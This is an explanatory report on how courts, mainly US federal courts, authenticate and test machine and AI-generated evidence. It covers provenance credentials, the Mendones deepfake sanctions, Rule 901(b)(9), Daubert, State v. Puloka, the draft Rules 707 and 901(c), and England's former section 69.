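A hash can't detect changes made before an examiner recorded it. Provenance records are meant to cover that earlier period by starting at the moment of capture. The main standard for these records, known to the public as Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

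When a camera that supports the standard saves a picture, it computes a hash of the picture. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and use the signer's public certificate to check the signature. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry that describes the edit and links it to the earlier record.

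If the bystander's phone had attached a signed record to the crash photograph, changing the pixels by 8 levels would have broken the match between picture and record, even if the change happened before any lawyer or examiner saw the file. But whoever changed the pixels could also have deleted the record, and its absence would hardly be suspicious, because most photographs have none. Social media platforms often remove such records, along with other metadata, when they compress or resize an upload.

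A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the file. It does not show that the scene was real, since a camera can sign a photograph of a monitor. Cameras can also sign images they shouldn't. A photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could turn an image from a camera that did not support signing into a signed picture. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service for the Z6III and then revoked the certificates it had issued.

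Adoption is growing, but slowly for courts' purposes. Daniel writes that Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined the coalition or related efforts, and that the US National Security Agency endorsed the approach in January 2025. But he adds that the vast majority of photographs people submit as evidence still carry no provenance data. For now, a valid record helps support the few photographs that have one, and courts can't reasonably count its absence against the rest.

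### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In the best-known American case of a court detecting a deepfake, the judge used hardly any of these tools. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, the plaintiffs in a California housing dispute, asked for judgment without a trial in March 2025 and submitted videos, photographs and messages in support. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court suspected that AI had created or altered several of them.

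Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. The judge compared them with another video in the file that she took to be a real recording of Haas. According to the judge's findings, which Berman quotes, the person in the suspect videos had a different accent and different gestures, spoke in a monotone without natural pauses, and had little facial expression. Her mouth didn't match her words, and the footage looped. The judge concluded that both videos were deepfakes.

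She found problems in other exhibits too. A picture from a Ring doorbell camera showed a man in color against a black-and-white background, and she concluded that someone had stitched him in. Two screenshots supposedly came from different messaging platforms but had the same menu bar.

The metadata also looked wrong. It included a copyright claim, which such files don't usually contain, and the judge suspected that someone had added information later. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded one of the videos. Maridol Mendones said that the videos involved AI but that Haas had supplied them. The judge didn't believe her, partly because Apple's own AI features require a much newer iPhone. This argument is weak on its own, since anyone can make a deepfake with another company's software and the judge herself doubted the metadata, but the comparison of the videos didn't depend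 on it.

In July, the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end their case. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), they contested her tentative ruling but failed to appear at the hearing on September 9. She imposed a terminating sanction and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file it again. She considered a fine too mild, and merely excluding the fakes "effectively toothless" because other fakes might get past the court. She also declined to refer the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution, which she called both too severe and not remedial enough. On November 6, she refused to reconsider. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes the case as possibly one of the first of its kind.

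The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that there aren't enough forensic analysts to check suspected AI fakes. The Haas videos were easy to catch. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks they may be among the worst deepfakes ever made. The judge caught them by watching, listening and comparing, but she would not have noticed changes of at most 8 levels in a photograph's pixels.

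## How does a court decide that a machine gives accurate results?

US federal courts have two tests for a machine's accuracy. Rule 901(b)(9) sets a low threshold for authentication, and Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, sets a higher one for reliability. Courts may apply either test to the same machine, often depending on whether a human expert presents the result.

### Describing the process

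Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists examples of how to authenticate an item. The ninth is evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result." Under this method, called *process validation*, the court accepts an output because someone has shown that the system behind it produces accurate results. The drafters' notes mention X-rays and computers. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth traces the provision to 1968, when the drafters wanted a way to admit computerized business records.

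For familiar technology, a judge can skip the proof by taking *judicial notice*, which means accepting a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it.

Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a party replace the witness with a written certificate, in which a qualified person states that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) similarly allows a certificate for copied files. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, gives the example of a printout showing that someone plugged a particular USB drive into a computer. The certificate would have to describe how the operating system records such connections, why that process is accurate, and how the printout reflects what the computer stored.

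### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 asks more. The party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check for themselves whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. Judges usually start from five factors, which a federal court listed in a ruling published with Courthouse News' *Louisiana State Police can't exclude DOJ report about pattern of excessive force* (2025):

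- whether anyone has tested the technique
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

No factor is decisive, and judges can leave some out or add others. For example, a judge might accept a technique that has a well-measured error rate but little published research.

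Some states, including Washington, still use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Its only criterion is general acceptance, so the judge mainly has to find out what specialists think. *Daubert* also requires the judge to examine their reasons.

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a program's output is submitted without an expert. If an engineer uses a program to calculate the truck's speed in the crash case and then testifies about it, the judge examines the program as part of her method. But a clerk who knows only which button to press could submit the printout with no expert testifying. At a January 2026 hearing, recorded in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026), Roth said that without a human expert, little except authentication and perhaps Rule 403 would keep the output out of evidence. The committee's draft Rule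 707 is meant to close this gap for AI output.

At the same hearing, the Florida defense lawyer Christina Cambo doubted that *Daubert* would work for AI. She argued that it depends on a human who can explain the method, and even the developers of AI systems can't say exactly how the systems reach their results. Roth thought judges had plenty of practice, because they apply *Daubert* to machine conclusions "all the time" when an expert relies on them. Her example was TrueAllele, a DNA program with 170,000 lines of code and no machine learning. Expert testimony based on such a program already raises questions about whether the other side can see the code and the test data.

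### A digital tack on the Mexican border

One night in January 2003, Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area near the Mexican border. Prosecutors charged him with illegally reentering the United States. He testified that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. To show where that was, prosecutors offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack labeled with those coordinates. The tack was clearly north of the border.

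The defense lawyer could ask the agent whether she had recorded the coordinates correctly, but not about the tack, because she hadn't made it. No other witness explained where the tack came from. He objected that the image was *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

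Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) rejected the objection. A satellite image alone asserts nothing because, like a photograph, it only shows a scene at one moment. But the tack asserts that this spot on the map has those coordinates. If a person had placed and labeled it by hand, it would have been hearsay, like an X drawn on a treasure map.

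Nothing in the trial record showed how the tack got there, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves. An identical tack appeared, and they took judicial notice that the program had placed the one at trial. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts. A person had typed the coordinates, but the program had calculated where they belonged on the map, so the tack wasn't hearsay. The court held that it therefore didn't violate the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Five other federal appeals courts had already held that machine output is not hearsay, and the same reasoning would presumably cover an AI reading.

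The court did not test the tack's accuracy. Kozinski acknowledged that machines can malfunction, give inconsistent results or be tampered with, but he treated these as problems of authentication. If the defense had objected on that ground, the prosecutors would have had to show that Google Earth was reliable and that the coordinates were right. They could have called a Google Earth programmer or someone who often used the program, or asked the judge to take judicial notice. The defense never raised authentication, so nobody had to establish how far off the GPS reading might have been, or whether Google Earth had correctly lined up its satellite image with the coordinates and the border.

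The judges' own experiment didn't resolve those questions either. It showed that Google Earth gives the same result each time for the same coordinates, but a machine can be consistent and still be wrong. A misaligned map would have put the tack in the same wrong place every time.

### Does Rule 901(b)(9) belong among the authentication rules?

Lawyers seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9), at least in cases that produce a written opinion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. The proponent of the evidence had used the rule in only two of the 19. More often, the judge brought it up, or the opponent did to argue that the proponent should have used it. In the other 17 cases, the proponent had relied on something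 else, most commonly an ordinary witness who knew about the item. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 cases, including 10 of those 17.

The sample is small, and it omits every case in which a judge admitted a machine's output without writing about it. Still, the opinions show that courts differ in how closely they examine accuracy. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the appeals court accepted testimony from a witness who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, though she didn't know how the device worked internally. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal court in Mississippi was stricter about data on a UPS truck's movements. It held that the certificates offered with the data were not enough because they didn't address the system's accuracy.

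Only one of the 19 cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organize. The judge declined to admit the spreadsheets wholesale based on a certificate that did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9), which he calls "an apple among oranges." He points out that every other example in Rule 901(b) is a way to authenticate one particular item, such as a letter or a recording. Rule 901(b)(9) is about a system that can produce any number of items, each of which may still need authentication. The difference matters in practice because all the examples share Rule 901's low threshold. A program that a judge thinks is probably inaccurate can satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), though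 it would fail Rule 702.

Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, replied in a memo in October 2025. He agreed that the rule is "problematic" because it mixes up authenticity and reliability, but he advised the committee not to take up repeal for now. He said courts might still need the rule for simple machines, such as electric scales and blood pressure machines. The committee agreed in November, calling the rule "an odd fit" but keeping it.

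Nearly all of the 19 opinions concerned evidence from phones, computers, GPS devices and similar electronics, and none involved a scale or a blood pressure machine. Even so, the Texas Law Review essay also concludes that Rule 901(b)(9) should perhaps stay for now, because ordinary witnesses often present data from such devices, and then it may be the only rule under which anyone asks whether the device is accurate. Imwinkelried seems right that the question belongs elsewhere, but repealing the rule before replacing it would leave courts with even less reason to ask.

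### State v. Puloka

A Washington murder case shows what can happen when a judge does examine a machine's method. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of blurry video of it on an iPhone. The original was already in evidence, but the defense also wanted the jury to see a version that its expert had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and then processed in Adobe Premiere Pro.

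Forensic analysts enlarge images too, but they use fixed formulas. If two neighboring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 120, one standard method gives a new pixel halfway between them a value of 110, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. An AI enhancement program instead uses patterns from the many other pictures it was trained on to choose a value that a sharp image would probably have there. That might be 110, or 40 if the surrounding blur resembles the edge of a dark object.

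Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a law firm's summary, describes the prosecution's objections. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the program had also removed some information and changed shapes and colors. An ordinary formula would also have had to fill in 15 of every 16 pixels, so the pixel count proves less than it seems to. The AI version was hard to defend because the new values depended on pictures of other things, and nobody in court could say which pictures.

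The defense expert was a videographer and filmmaker who, according to Resch in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, had no forensic training. He admitted that he didn't know what videos the developers had trained the program on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

On March 29, 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test, so the ruling depended largely on whose acceptance of the program counted. The defense could point to video producers, who routinely use such programs, but the judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also found that the video failed the state's versions of Rules 702 and 403, because it represented "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown" and because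 arguing about the program risked a trial within the trial. The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved this kind of video. *Daubert* would probably have led to the same result, because the defense had no validation tests to offer. In *Swinton*, the state's witness had at least tried his program on a bite whose source he knew. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* reports that the company that makes the Topaz program posted a warning on its own forum the same month, strongly advising against any forensic or legal use.

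Jurors couldn't have judged the picture's accuracy by its clarity. Resch cites a 2024 paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which proved that the minimum uncertainty about the true scene rises as programs of this type produce more realistic pictures. If the pictures look perfectly realistic, the uncertainty is at least twice that inherent in the blurry original.

### Evidence that nobody can cross-examine

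Lawyers use cross-examination to find out whether a witness is lying, speaking unclearly, misremembering or mistaken about what she saw. Roth argues that machines have comparable weaknesses, which she calls *black box dangers*. A program can be designed, or can learn from its training data, to give false results. It can also give ambiguous output or analyze an event incorrectly. People can cause any of these problems when they design the machine, enter data or operate it. Wear or interference can cause them too.

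Questioning the programmer or the technicians who ran the machine is of limited help. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a blood test that technicians had run on a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its chemical components. The technicians couldn't say from their own knowledge whether the blood contained drugs and could only refer to the data the machine had printed. With machine learning, programmers often can't predict what their program will do. Roth warns that an expert who reads out a machine's result can create a "veneer of scrutiny" while the machine goes largely unexamined.

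In *Beyond the Witness*, Cheng and Nunn trace the problem to evidence law's origins in a time when people made things and observed events one at a time, so it made sense to question whoever was responsible. A person who wanted to know whether a handmade chair was safe would ask the carpenter. The safety of a factory-made chair depends far more on the design and the quality checks than on any one worker. Cheng and Nunn put video cameras in the same category, since people trust footage because of what they know about cameras, regardless of who set up the particular camera. They call cross-examination "a poor instrument for probing processes" and would give the parties more power to access and test a process.

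Some questions about a machine's output are not about the process that produced it. Cheng and Nunn give the example of a photographer who takes a series of pictures to show how a building deteriorated. Whether the camera records scenes accurately is a question about the process, but the court has to rely on the photographer's honesty about when she took the pictures, so she should testify.

Roth proposes similar access. Before trial, the opponent could run the program with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. If necessary, the opponent could also see the source code and records of the machine's earlier results. At trial, lawyers could use inconsistent results against a machine as they now use a witness's inconsistent statements.

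But someone has to hand over the information. Kaitlyn Stone, a litigator who testified at the committee's January hearing, expected AI developers to fight any demand for their training data. She added that even experts with full access can't trace every step from a user's input to a language model's answer. That makes reading the code less useful, but it mostly doesn't affect testing, because an opponent who can run a model on a thousand images with known answers can count its mistakes without knowing what causes them.

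The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that prosecutors can't submit a laboratory analyst's certificate in place of testimony, because the defendant has a right to cross-examine the analyst. But under *Lizarraga-Tirado*, that right doesn't extend to the raw output of a machine. Cheng and Nunn regard *Melendez-Diaz* as an anomaly caused by the law's focus on witnesses. Roth would extend the right to machines. She argues that a machine whose output accuses a defendant can count as a witness, and that confronting it should mean a real chance to challenge its credibility. Some judges have called this impossible or impractical, and Welton (2024) answers them with a guide that shows defense lawyers how to do it.

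### What a validation test measures

Police radar is a simple example of a machine that people can test against known answers. A radar gun sends out radio waves and measures how much a moving car changes the frequency of the echo:

$$\text{change in frequency} = \frac{2 \times \text{speed of car} \times \text{frequency of radar}}{\text{speed of light}}$$

If the gun transmits at 24.15 gigahertz and a car comes straight toward it at 35 miles per hour, the change is about 2,520 hertz. An officer can therefore check the gun by striking a tuning fork that vibrates at 2,520 hertz and holding it in front of the antenna. The display should read 35.

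The tuning fork checks the radar gun's electronics, but not whether the officer aimed at the right car or at what angle. If the gun points 20 degrees away from the car's direction of travel, it measures only about 94% of the car's speed, so a car doing 60 registers as 56. This error is known and can be calculated, and it favors the driver.

Breath-alcohol machines, which report grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath, are also checked against a known answer. A technician feeds the machine a gas with a known concentration, say 0.080, and checks that the reading is close enough. A machine that is working properly can still read too high if the person has alcohol in his mouth from a recent drink or burp. Officers therefore commonly watch the person for about 15 minutes beforehand and take two samples, which have to agree closely. Roth treats the rules for breath machines as a model for other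 kinds of machine evidence.

These routines satisfy much of *Daubert*. Running known samples tests the machine and measures its error rate, and the rules for operators are the standards. But an error rate holds only for conditions similar to those of the test. Roth points out that researchers often validate machines under idealized conditions, while investigators tend to use DNA-interpretation programs on the hardest samples, such as degraded ones or complex mixtures from several people.

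Some outputs can't be tested against a known answer. DNA programs, for example, often report a statistic for how strongly the evidence links a suspect to a sample. Researchers can mix DNA from known people and count how often a program wrongly includes someone who didn't contribute, but it is much harder to check whether a statistic of one billion should have been one million. Roth notes that a program could rarely include the wrong person and still report a statistic that is off by orders of magnitude. Competing programs have reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

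A court that relies on an error rate also assumes that nobody picked the input because it would cause an error. If a machine gets 1 in 1,000 ordinary samples wrong, a court can reasonably treat any single result as very likely correct. But if someone privately tries thousands of samples and submits one that he knows the machine gets wrong, that result will be wrong, even though the error rate for ordinary samples is still 1 in 1,000.

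Drivers try to fool breath machines, but they get only a few attempts and have to blow while an officer watches. Someone who prepares a digital file can often run the same checking software on it as many times as he likes before anyone else sees the result.

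## What would the draft US rules on AI output and deepfakes require?

Two draft rules would change how US federal judges handle AI evidence. Rule 707 covers conclusions that everyone agrees came from an AI system, such as a model's verdict that a photograph is fake. A party that offered such a conclusion without an expert would have to prove that it is reliable. Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, would sometimes require a party to persuade the judge that a picture or recording is genuine before the jury could see or hear it. Neither rule is in force, and the committee that drafted them put both on hold in 2026.

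### Rule 707 and AI output without an expert

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by offering a program's output without an expert. The May 2026 revision would apply when AI produced the evidence, no expert witness presents it, and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion if a person testified to it. It would apply, for example, if the trucking company offered a chatbot's conclusion about the crash photograph through the paralegal who uploaded it.

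The proponent would have to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the output meets Rule 702's four requirements: it would help the jury, it is based on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A written certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough, because it proves only that the output is authentic.

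It isn't obvious what "sufficient facts or data" means for a neural network. The draft's explanatory note makes the requirements more concrete by listing five things that a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid output, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
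- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether organizations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licenses
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what a human expert with the same conclusion would have to disclose

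The item on similar circumstances addresses Roth's complaint about how researchers validate DNA programs.

When nobody can explain a system's results, the note advises judges to find, in most cases, that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. So nobody would have to trace how a network got from a particular picture to a particular answer, provided that it had done well enough on pictures with known answers. The note doesn't specify how low the error rate must be.

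The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, with no fixed number of days. Facts that a judge can accept by judicial notice would be exempt. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, gave the example of distances from Google Maps, which courts already accept this way.

The definition of AI comes from a 2020 federal statute. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for human-defined objectives. Read literally, this includes simple devices such as thermostats, though their output seldom amounts to expert testimony.

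### Objections to Rule 707

The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and held two hearings on it in January 2026. It received 59 written comments before the comment period closed in February. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it.

Many critics thought the published rule, which applied to "machine-generated" evidence, covered too much. Some also found its exception for simple scientific instruments vague. The committee dropped the exception and replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" to make clear that the rule would not cover things like faxes, emails and data copied from phones.

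The boundary is still hard to draw. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, whose tools extract data from phones. An exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, she said, but if someone feeds the data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool is doing an expert's work. The Justice Department, which would rather have no Rule 707, worried that many technologies commonly used in court combine AI with other methods.

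People also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) contends that the published text would let in more unreliable testimony. Roth rejected this type of objection in a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. "On the contrary," she wrote, "the status quo already allows this." She has a point about the current rules. The critics' worry makes more sense as a prediction that some lawyers who now hire an expert to be safe might decide the new rule lets them do without one.

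Other commenters thought that always requiring an expert would be too strict, since unbiased validation tests can also show that a system is reliable. Capra prepared three versions of the rule for the committee:

| Version | Expert needed to get the output admitted? | Expert needed in front of the jury? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | No |
| Two | Ordinarily, with exceptions | No |
| Three | Always | Yes |

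The members preferred Version Two. In "exceptional circumstances", it would let a judge rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate. Roth noted that even when this version requires an expert, the expert might not have to testify, because courts already accept experts' affidavits in hearings on reliability.

A jury could therefore hear an AI conclusion with nobody to cross-examine about it. The opponent could still challenge the conclusion with studies, other experts or examples of contradictory outputs from the system. The draft note also suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

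Some people objected to copying Rule 702 at all, arguing in written testimony for the January 15 hearing that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee kept the Rule 702 requirements. If AI output had been given a separate standard, an expert who relied on AI would have had to satisfy both standards.

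The most basic objection was that the rule is premature. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, said the problem of AI evidence offered without an expert had not yet come up in court. She thought judges could already demand experts under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem is already occurring, especially in criminal cases, and Owens said federal defenders were already seeing such evidence.

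These positions fit the two sides' interests, because prosecutors offer much of the machine evidence in criminal trials and defenders have to respond to it. Counting published opinions won't settle the disagreement, because those opinions leave out evidence that judges admitted without comment.

### Rule 901(c) and deepfakes

Rule 901(c) began as a proposal by Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm that the committee considered in November 2024, according to *The End of Reality?* (2025) by NAPCO, an association of court leaders. The committee has since prepared its own working draft but has not approved it.

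Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose the trucking company claims the crash photograph is a deepfake, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance it is genuine. If the company has no evidence of fabrication, the ordinary low threshold applies, and the jury sees the photograph as long as jurors could reasonably believe the bystander. If the company has such evidence, the judge must exclude the photograph. If the judge instead put the chance at 60%, she would admit the photograph in either case, and the company could still argue to the jury that it is fake.

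The higher standard would make witnesses less useful. Capra told the committee that a proponent can currently answer a credible deepfake claim with a witness who recognizes the people in the video. According to the draft note, a witness's knowledge would not ordinarily be enough under the new standard, because a person can sincerely mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording. This reasoning is less convincing for a witness like the bystander, who says she took the picture herself, but the note does not distinguish her from a witness who only recognizes the people shown.

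Capra said the draft would change the results of two recent cases. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Under draft Rule 901(c), the proponent would have needed more. The other case is apparently *Matter of M.S.* from New York, in which the dissent complained that the majority had shifted the burden of proof. Under the draft, the proponent would have faced a higher burden only after the challenger produced evidence of fabrication.

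The committee hasn't settled which fakes the rule should cover. Capra wants to limit it to generative AI because other fakes are easier to detect. He said even the companies that make AI tools can't find a reliable detector. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that oversees all the federal rules committees, asked why other forgeries should be treated differently. Judge Jesse Furman, the evidence committee's chair, pointed out that a rule for all fakes would not need a definition of generative AI. Capra replied that such a rule would disturb settled law, for example on social media posts.

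Under the current wording, a judge might have to work out which software someone used before knowing which standard applies. It is also doubtful whether the wording covers a real photograph with slightly altered pixels.

Shapiro asked how anyone could produce the evidence needed to challenge a deepfake if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at which device the item came from and whether it sits among other genuine items. Furman worried that the requirement might be too easy to meet, since a defendant could swear that he is not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. The requirement would probably be easiest to meet for people who appear in a recording and can deny under oath that the event happened. A party who wasn't there would have to rely on the file's history.

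The draft would also apply to items that Rule 902 treats as self-authenticating, such as newspapers. A party who planned to call something a deepfake would have to say so before trial, unless the judge ordered otherwise. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from this requirement, because defendants don't want to reveal their strategy.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to dismiss genuine evidence. Once jurors know AI can fabricate a video, a defendant can claim that a real video is fake and hope they believe him. This advantage is called the *liar's dividend*.

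The note to draft Rule 901(c) relies on existing rules to limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. If a party offers evidence only to show that nobody can trust recordings anymore, the judge can exclude it under Rule 403 as distracting and confusing. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected it to Peterson's case. Judges can also stop lawyers from claiming without evidence that a recording is fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defense lawyer had argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

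But judges have to use these powers. In a Berkeley Technology Law Journal article, Audrey Mitchell describes a trial in which the defense asked a government agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The judge allowed the questions even though the defense lawyer could offer no support for the theory.

Rule 901(c) would not necessarily have prevented this, because it governs when the judge must examine a video's authenticity, not what lawyers may suggest to a jury. Mitchell recommends reminding lawyers that the ethics rules forbid frivolous claims. She also suggests that judges issue standing orders that provide for a pretrial hearing on deepfake claims and keep baseless claims from the jury.

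### How many judges have dealt with deepfakes?

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges in early 2026. About 45% responded, and only 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the others, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering a claim of fabrication, as the draft would, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. But only 5 of the 15 judges who had encountered a challenge thought the committee should consider changes, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford.

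The survey supports those who want to wait, but it counted only fakes that someone had challenged. One judge's response described a fabrication that nobody seems to have caught in time. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to another person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so Rule 901(c) might not have applied.

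Lawyers would also rarely offer a deepfake knowingly, because doing so is a crime, as one committee member pointed out, and it violates their duty of candor to the court. These deterrents don't help when the lawyer has been fooled too. Furman thought deepfakes might appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases.

### The drafts on hold

The committee couldn't agree on Rule 901(c) at its meeting on May 7, 2026. Some members said that judges had long dealt with forgeries under the existing rules and that the committee should wait for real examples. Others replied that deepfakes were sure to reach the courts and that rulemaking takes years. The committee decided to discuss both drafts with AI experts and trial lawyers at a small conference in the fall. It therefore had no AI rule to recommend when its parent committee met in June.

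Because a federal rule has to go through several more stages, December 2029 is now the earliest realistic date for either draft to take effect. Rule 901(c) could have taken effect on December 1, 2028, if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away in any form.

The fall meeting took place in Boston on October 15. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes its purpose as evaluating whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable as the technology changes.

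OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). OpenAI told the judiciary that there might never be a scientific method for detecting them, even if technology keeps improving, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026).

That warning supports Capra's argument that jurors can't be expected to spot deepfakes. But a judge looking at the same pixels would have no reliable way to spot them either. If OpenAI is right, disputes under Rule 901(c) would mostly depend on evidence from outside the picture, such as who made the file, which device it came from and who has held it since.

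The meeting doesn't seem to have brought the rules much closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes this to concerns about burdens on litigators, rulemaking that moves more slowly than the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

If the committee shelves the drafts, judges will keep using Rules 403, 702 and 901. They could still ask questions from the draft notes, such as whether anyone has validated a system in similar circumstances, but they would not have to.

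### State measures

States can act without waiting for the federal committee. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented parties to independently verify any evidence, citations and legal authorities that generative AI produces. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators risk sanctions that could end their case. Louisiana's Act 250, passed in 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it.

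Both measures put the duty on the person offering the evidence. They could deter a lawyer from submitting a chatbot's verdict on the crash photograph without checking it, but they don't give a judge a test for whether the verdict is reliable.

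## How do courts outside the United States test evidence from computers?

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. England had a stricter rule until 2000. After Parliament dropped it, courts convicted hundreds of people because of figures from a faulty accounting program. In Canada, the party offering an electronic record has to show that the system that stored it was sound, though presumptions often make this easy. India requires a signed certificate.

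### Section 69 and its repeal

England's former rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the main part. Before a court could admit a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact, the proponent had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The proponent also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

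Courts applied the section fairly leniently. In *R v. Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerized tills, although she didn't understand how the computer worked. She knew how the shop used the tills and had seen no sign of trouble. In *DPP v. McKeown* (1997), the clock on a police breath-testing machine was wrong by more than an hour. The House of Lords accepted the alcohol reading anyway, because the clock didn't affect how the machine measured alcohol.

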